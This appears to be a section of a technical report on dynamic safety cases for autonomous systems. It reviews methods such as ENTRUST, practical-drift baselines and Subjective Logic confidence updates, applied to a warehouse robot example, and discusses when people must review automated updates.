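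Indicators usually link the assurance case to operation. In UL 4600, these are measurements with thresholds, attached to claims. In NASA's project with mapping rovers, Sljivo and colleagues start from a diagram of each hazard and its protective measures, then choose quantities that affect the remaining risk, such as the number of position errors and their recent trend. Monitors on the rovers supply the data, and the ground control software evaluates the quantities the case relies on.

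Researchers differ on how much of the argument should change as a result. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) report in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* that the traditional view is that the argument should not change often, because one that needs updating after operation begins was invalid to start with, though their own work includes updating the case. Diemert wants a human expert to decide whenever the reasoning behind a critical system changes. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, would let software handle low-impact claims and leave high-stakes ones to people. A cautious division for the aisle might look like this.

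| Software may do this alone | A person has to approve this |
|---|---|
| Record a measurement and recalculate confidence | Change the formula or the threshold |
| Mark a claim as doubtful | Dismiss a doubt about a safety claim |
| Reduce authority to an allocation that the team has analysed | Add an allocation or raise the ceiling |
| Restore authority under conditions approved in advance | Relax those conditions |

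When machines such as a tractor and a baler are combined in the field, they need a safety case for a system that did not exist at design time. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* proposes building the case from modules that software can assemble and assess at runtime. In the version Diemert describes, experts write each module's assumptions and guarantees beforehand, and the software checks that they are compatible. This is similar to a conditional safety certificate, except that more of the safety argument is held on the machine.

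### Fill the gaps during operation

ENTRUST is the most fully worked-out method of this kind among those described here. Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues present it in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*. It has five stages before operation and two during it:

1. Engineers model the controller and the system, leaving unknown quantities open.
2. They verify the controller, for example that it never gets stuck.
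3. They fill in a standard argument as far as the evidence allows and mark the gaps.
4. They build the controller from the verified models.
5. They install the system and switch it on.
6. The controller observes changes, calculates which configurations still meet the requirements, and switches if necessary.
7. The software puts the results of that calculation into the gaps.

The argument has two main branches, one about the current configuration and the other about the controller's ability to find a new configuration after a change.

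In the first case study, the underwater vehicle has three sensors and runs in a simulator. Every 10 metres, it must take at least 20 accurate measurements and use no more than 120 joules of energy. If the controller cannot find a suitable configuration within two seconds of a change, the vehicle must stop. The researchers verified this stopping rule before operation, so its evidence stays the same in every configuration. The evidence for the measurement and energy requirements depends on how the sensors are performing, so its places in the assurance case remain empty until the vehicle runs.

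In one scenario, a sensor slowed from four measurements per second to one. If the vehicle had kept its old settings, it would have taken only 13 measurements per 10 metres. The controller compared 147 combinations of sensors and speeds, replaced the slow sensor with another, and raised the vehicle's speed from 2.8 to 3.2 metres per second. It then completed the assurance argument for the new configuration.

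The second case study is a currency-trading system with six services and two versions of each, which makes 64 configurations. At least 90% of its runs must succeed, and the services may take no more than five seconds in total. If the controller cannot find a suitable configuration within two seconds, the system places no orders. When one source of market data became less reliable, the controller switched to the other.

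The controller chose correctly in every scenario the researchers checked and in 120 further experiments with randomly chosen costs and energy use, on vehicles with three to six sensors. Comparing all configurations took less than 1.5 seconds for the three-sensor vehicle and less than 2 seconds for the trading system. The trading system has little time to spare before its two-second limit, although exceeding the limit only means missing some trades.

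Calculation time grows exponentially, and the researchers consider their version suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. Ten permissions can be allocated in 1,024 ways. Even at the vehicle's rate of about 10 milliseconds per check, checking them all would take about 10 seconds, so the aisle controller would need most of the results calculated in advance.

ENTRUST suits changing authority because an engineer can treat each allocation of authority as a configuration. The software also stores every version of the argument, so an investigator could find out what justified a robot's permission when an accident happened. But the researchers simulated all the changes and did not test the method in the real world. They also assume that the requirements are correct. If 20 measurements per 10 metres are too few to find a mine, the software will keep producing complete arguments for a vehicle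 that misses mines.

### Keep risk within the approved baseline

Some dangers develop too slowly to trigger an alarm. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) discuss *practical drift*, in which people relax one safety margin after another to get more work done. Nothing goes wrong at first, so they do not notice that the system now runs at a higher risk than anyone approved. Denney and Pai propose recording the approved risk as a *baseline* and recalculating the risk from operating data.

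The example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to locate the runway's centre line. If the markings are obscured, a protective measure is supposed to disengage the network. The numbers in the example are illustrative.

1. Before operation, disengagement worked in 24 of 32 tests, so its estimated reliability is 0.75.
2. To clear runways faster, the operators let the network stay in control for longer. In the next 10 taxi operations, disengagement fails four times by the original standard. The estimate becomes (24 + 6) / (32 + 10), or 0.71.
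3. The estimated chance of obscured markings rises from 5% to 6.7%.
4. A model that combines all the protective measures raises the chance of leaving the side of the runway from 1.60 × 10^-5 to 2.39 × 10^-5.

The new risk is 1.49 times the baseline. It still counts as "low" on the usual five-by-five risk matrix, so a manager who looked only at the matrix would see no change. If the operators also delay emergency braking, the risk rises to about 2.4 × 10^-4, which is 15 times the baseline and above the approved limit, even if no aircraft has left the runway.

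One step in the example is questionable, and an assurer should look for it elsewhere. The example counts six of the ten operations as successful disengagements, but also as operations in which the markings were visible. If nothing called for disengagement in those six, they are not evidence that disengagement works. Leaving them out gives 24 / 36, or 0.67. Similarly, only occasions when the warehouse controller had to revoke a permission should count as evidence about revocation.

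Denney and Pai also insist on continuing to measure against the original requirement after someone relaxes it. If a warehouse manager extends the permitted stopping time from two seconds to three, the software should still count every stop that takes longer than two, because counting only those longer than three would remove evidence of the added risk.

They warn that systems which trade safety against performance from moment to moment may start practical drift. This is a serious objection to proposals such as Weiss and Trapp's, in which a machine adjusts its performance to its current estimate of risk. Such adjustments, like extensions of a train's movement authority, are not drift if they stay within limits an assessor has approved and the approval covered how often the system would use its riskier settings. But suppose the assessor assumed that robots would drive fast 10% of the time,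 and they now do so 60% of the time. The risk may then have risen above the baseline, even though no robot has broken a rule.

### Prototypes and their evidence

Abeywickrama and colleagues intend their framework to cover design, operation and later modification, but so far they have built only the design part. Their example is a nuclear inspection robot that slows down when radiation passes one threshold and halts at a higher one. In both modes it ignores the operator's commands, so authority moves from a person to a safety controller. Model checking found that the controller, modelled with 209 states, can never get stuck.

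When an engineer saves a changed requirement, software reruns part of the analysis and rebuilds the corresponding argument. The researchers still insert the links to future monitors by hand. They plan to reopen a claim automatically when confidence falls below a threshold such as 0.95.

*A Dynamic Assurance Framework for an Autonomous Survey Drone* (Ryan Conmy, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and Stefanakos, 2024) uses continually updated measures of confidence. It examines two monitors in detail and connects the battery-charge monitor to the assurance case as a counterargument. A shortfall in charge then appears as a challenge to the case, which gives an operator more information than a warning light would. Linking one monitor is a useful demonstration, but a drone's whole safety case depends on much more than its battery.

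Collaborative robots, which work beside people without a fence, are a promising next application for dynamic safety cases because detailed standards already exist for them. Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) derive indicators and reusable arguments for features such as limits on force and speed in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a paper for a 2026 symposium. They also propose using a *digital twin*, a simulation linked to the real robot, to reduce uncertainty, and say that practical applications of dynamic safety cases are scarce. None of these three projects provides evidence that a dynamic case prevents accidents in regular service.

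### Update confidence in a claim

Diemert explains that a confidence figure such as 0.96 usually expresses an expert's degree of belief. A reader may misread it as meaning that the claim fails 4 times in 100. Diemert's alternative, a language called Certus, uses phrases such as "very high" belief and combines them mathematically. Belief can fall when evidence is missing or an indicator crosses its threshold. Certus's standard rules also cover defeaters, and *Certus* (2025) describes an automatic check that an argument follows those rules.

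Diemert judges that Certus fully meets 19 of 24 requirements, meets four more in principle, and only partly meets the last, which is coping with changes to the argument. He did the case study alone, on a prototype medical device. No one has yet tested whether other people find the phrases easier to interpret than numbers.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, keep the numbers but separate disbelief from ignorance. In *Subjective Logic*, an opinion about a claim consists of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. With *r* favourable and *s* unfavourable observations,

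b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Their example is a car's detector for traffic cones. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. During operation, a monitor examines ten video frames at a time. A frame counts against the detector if the detector misses at least half the cones within a set distance. Suppose this happens in two of the ten frames.

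1. The opinion from these frames is 8/12 belief, 2/12 disbelief and 2/12 uncertainty.
2. Adding them to the earlier evidence gives a belief of 2,342 / 2,452, or 0.955, and a disbelief of 0.044.
3. The method then imposes a penalty by moving belief to disbelief in proportion to the strength of the violation. The simplest formula that fits this description moves 2/12 of the belief. Belief falls to 0.796 and disbelief rises to 0.203.

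Because of the penalty, two bad frames affect the claim immediately, even though they would otherwise make little difference among more than 2,400 observations.

Recovery is much slower. By the same formulas, belief returns to 0.956 only after almost 900 sets of ten faultless frames. Herd and Heinemann add uncertainty to the starting opinion because the quality of the test data is uncertain. If the opinion started with a belief of 0.86 and an uncertainty of 0.10, belief would fall to 0.70 and recover after four faultless sets. The speed of recovery therefore depends heavily on an expert's judgement about the test data.

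The published monitor also counts a frame with no cones as a success, so the confidence it assigns to the cone detector would rise on an empty road. Herd and Heinemann ran their tests in a simulator, which provides the position of every cone. A real car has no such record, so identifying missed cones would require another sensor or a later human check. The method also treats successive sets of frames as independent, although one parked truck can hide the same cones in many of them. Herd and Heinemann plan to address this last problem.

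They suggest that operators act only when a drop in confidence persists, to prevent unstable reactions. This is sensible for deciding when to retrain a detector, but a worker in the aisle needs protection within two seconds. Confidence updates should therefore supplement the fast monitors. For example, an update could lower a robot's speed limit for the next shift, while the light beams continue to stop it immediately.

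### Is a self-updating case still independent?

Safety cases are slow to update because, as Abeywickrama and colleagues describe, the work is largely manual, costly and prone to error. A case that an assessor approved in March may therefore no longer match the warehouse by winter. Software can compare the case's claims with the data every day. Automated checks are also harder to postpone than meetings, which matters when a manager would rather avoid bad news, such as robots taking longer to stop.

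Defenders can also argue that the assessor has already made the important decision. With ENTRUST, people approve the requirements, the verified controller and the form of the argument, and the software only fills in results. ETCS similarly issues movement authorities continually under rules that an independent body has assessed.

The objection to updating the case automatically is that the system supplies the evidence used to assess it. If a beam sensor fails to count a worker, the controller grants the robot access to the aisle, and the updated case records that the aisle was empty. The same fault makes both the robot's decision and the assessment wrong. The new version may also go unread, in which case nobody can disagree with it, and an argument with every box filled in looks convincing. *Defeater Cards* points out that people can manipulate numerical measures of confidence to create an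 illusion of rigour, and an operator who earns more when confidence is high has a motive to do so.

The objection is right that an independent judgement requires someone with no stake in the result to decide whether the claims, evidence and limits are good enough. Software can apply that decision to new data but cannot make it again. An updated case therefore keeps its independent backing only while each update follows the rules the assessor approved. When the data suggest that a rule is wrong, the software should reduce the system's authority and call a person.

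Some of the evidence has to come from outside the system. In the warehouse, someone could once a month compare a day of camera footage with the beam counts. Diemert describes a railway project, safe.trAIn, in which an independent authority assesses each version of the case and concentrates on the latest changes. This works for software releases, but not for permissions that change every few minutes. For those, the assessor has to examine the rule that changes them and a sample of its results.

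Such reviews will not remove all doubt. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, expect some uncertainty to remain because both AI-based systems and their surroundings are complex. They recommend repeated assessment that shows how strong each claim is. The operator should then limit the system's authority to what the weakest necessary claim can support.

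### Review the case and decide when to reopen it

A reviewer can learn more from a few probes than from reading the diagram from top to bottom:

1. Pick an allocation from last week's log and find the part of the argument that covers it.
2. Follow one revocation from the sensor to the stopped wheels, and compare each delay with the figure in the case.
3. Read the doubts that the team dismissed. A safety claim with no recorded doubts probably has not had a serious review.
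4. For each indicator, ask what counts as a success and whether confidence grows when nothing happens.
5. Compare today's thresholds and speed limits with the ones the assessor approved.
6. Disconnect a source of data. The claims that rely on it should become doubtful, and the robot should lose any authority that depends on them.

The operator should decide before operation which events reopen the case, and what authority the system keeps until somebody has dealt with them.

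| Event | What to reassess | Authority in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a person in an aisle that the controller recorded as empty | Granting conditions and beams | No robot enters the aisle |
| A robot keeps moving beyond its permitted stopping time, even once | Revocation timing and brakes | The robot stays out of service |
| The site adds an entrance, a robot model or another way to command a robot | Hazard analysis and reachable allocations | The addition stays out of use |
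| Revocations become more frequent than the team assumed | Reliability figures and test intervals | Lower speed or fewer permissions |
| Estimated risk rises for several months | Every margin relaxed since approval | The approved settings return |
| A software agent receives a new model or tool | Whether the old tests still apply | Only actions that do not rely on those tests |
| Another site reports a new kind of accident or attack | Whether the same thing could happen here | Depends on the possible harm |
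| Someone wants to raise the authority ceiling | The whole case | The old ceiling remains |

Some of these changes may also count as a substantial modification under European law. When several doubts arise together, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* advises investigating the most significant first. The beams' failure to detect a worker should therefore be investigated before a small rise in the yearly risk estimate, even if the estimate arrived a week earlier.
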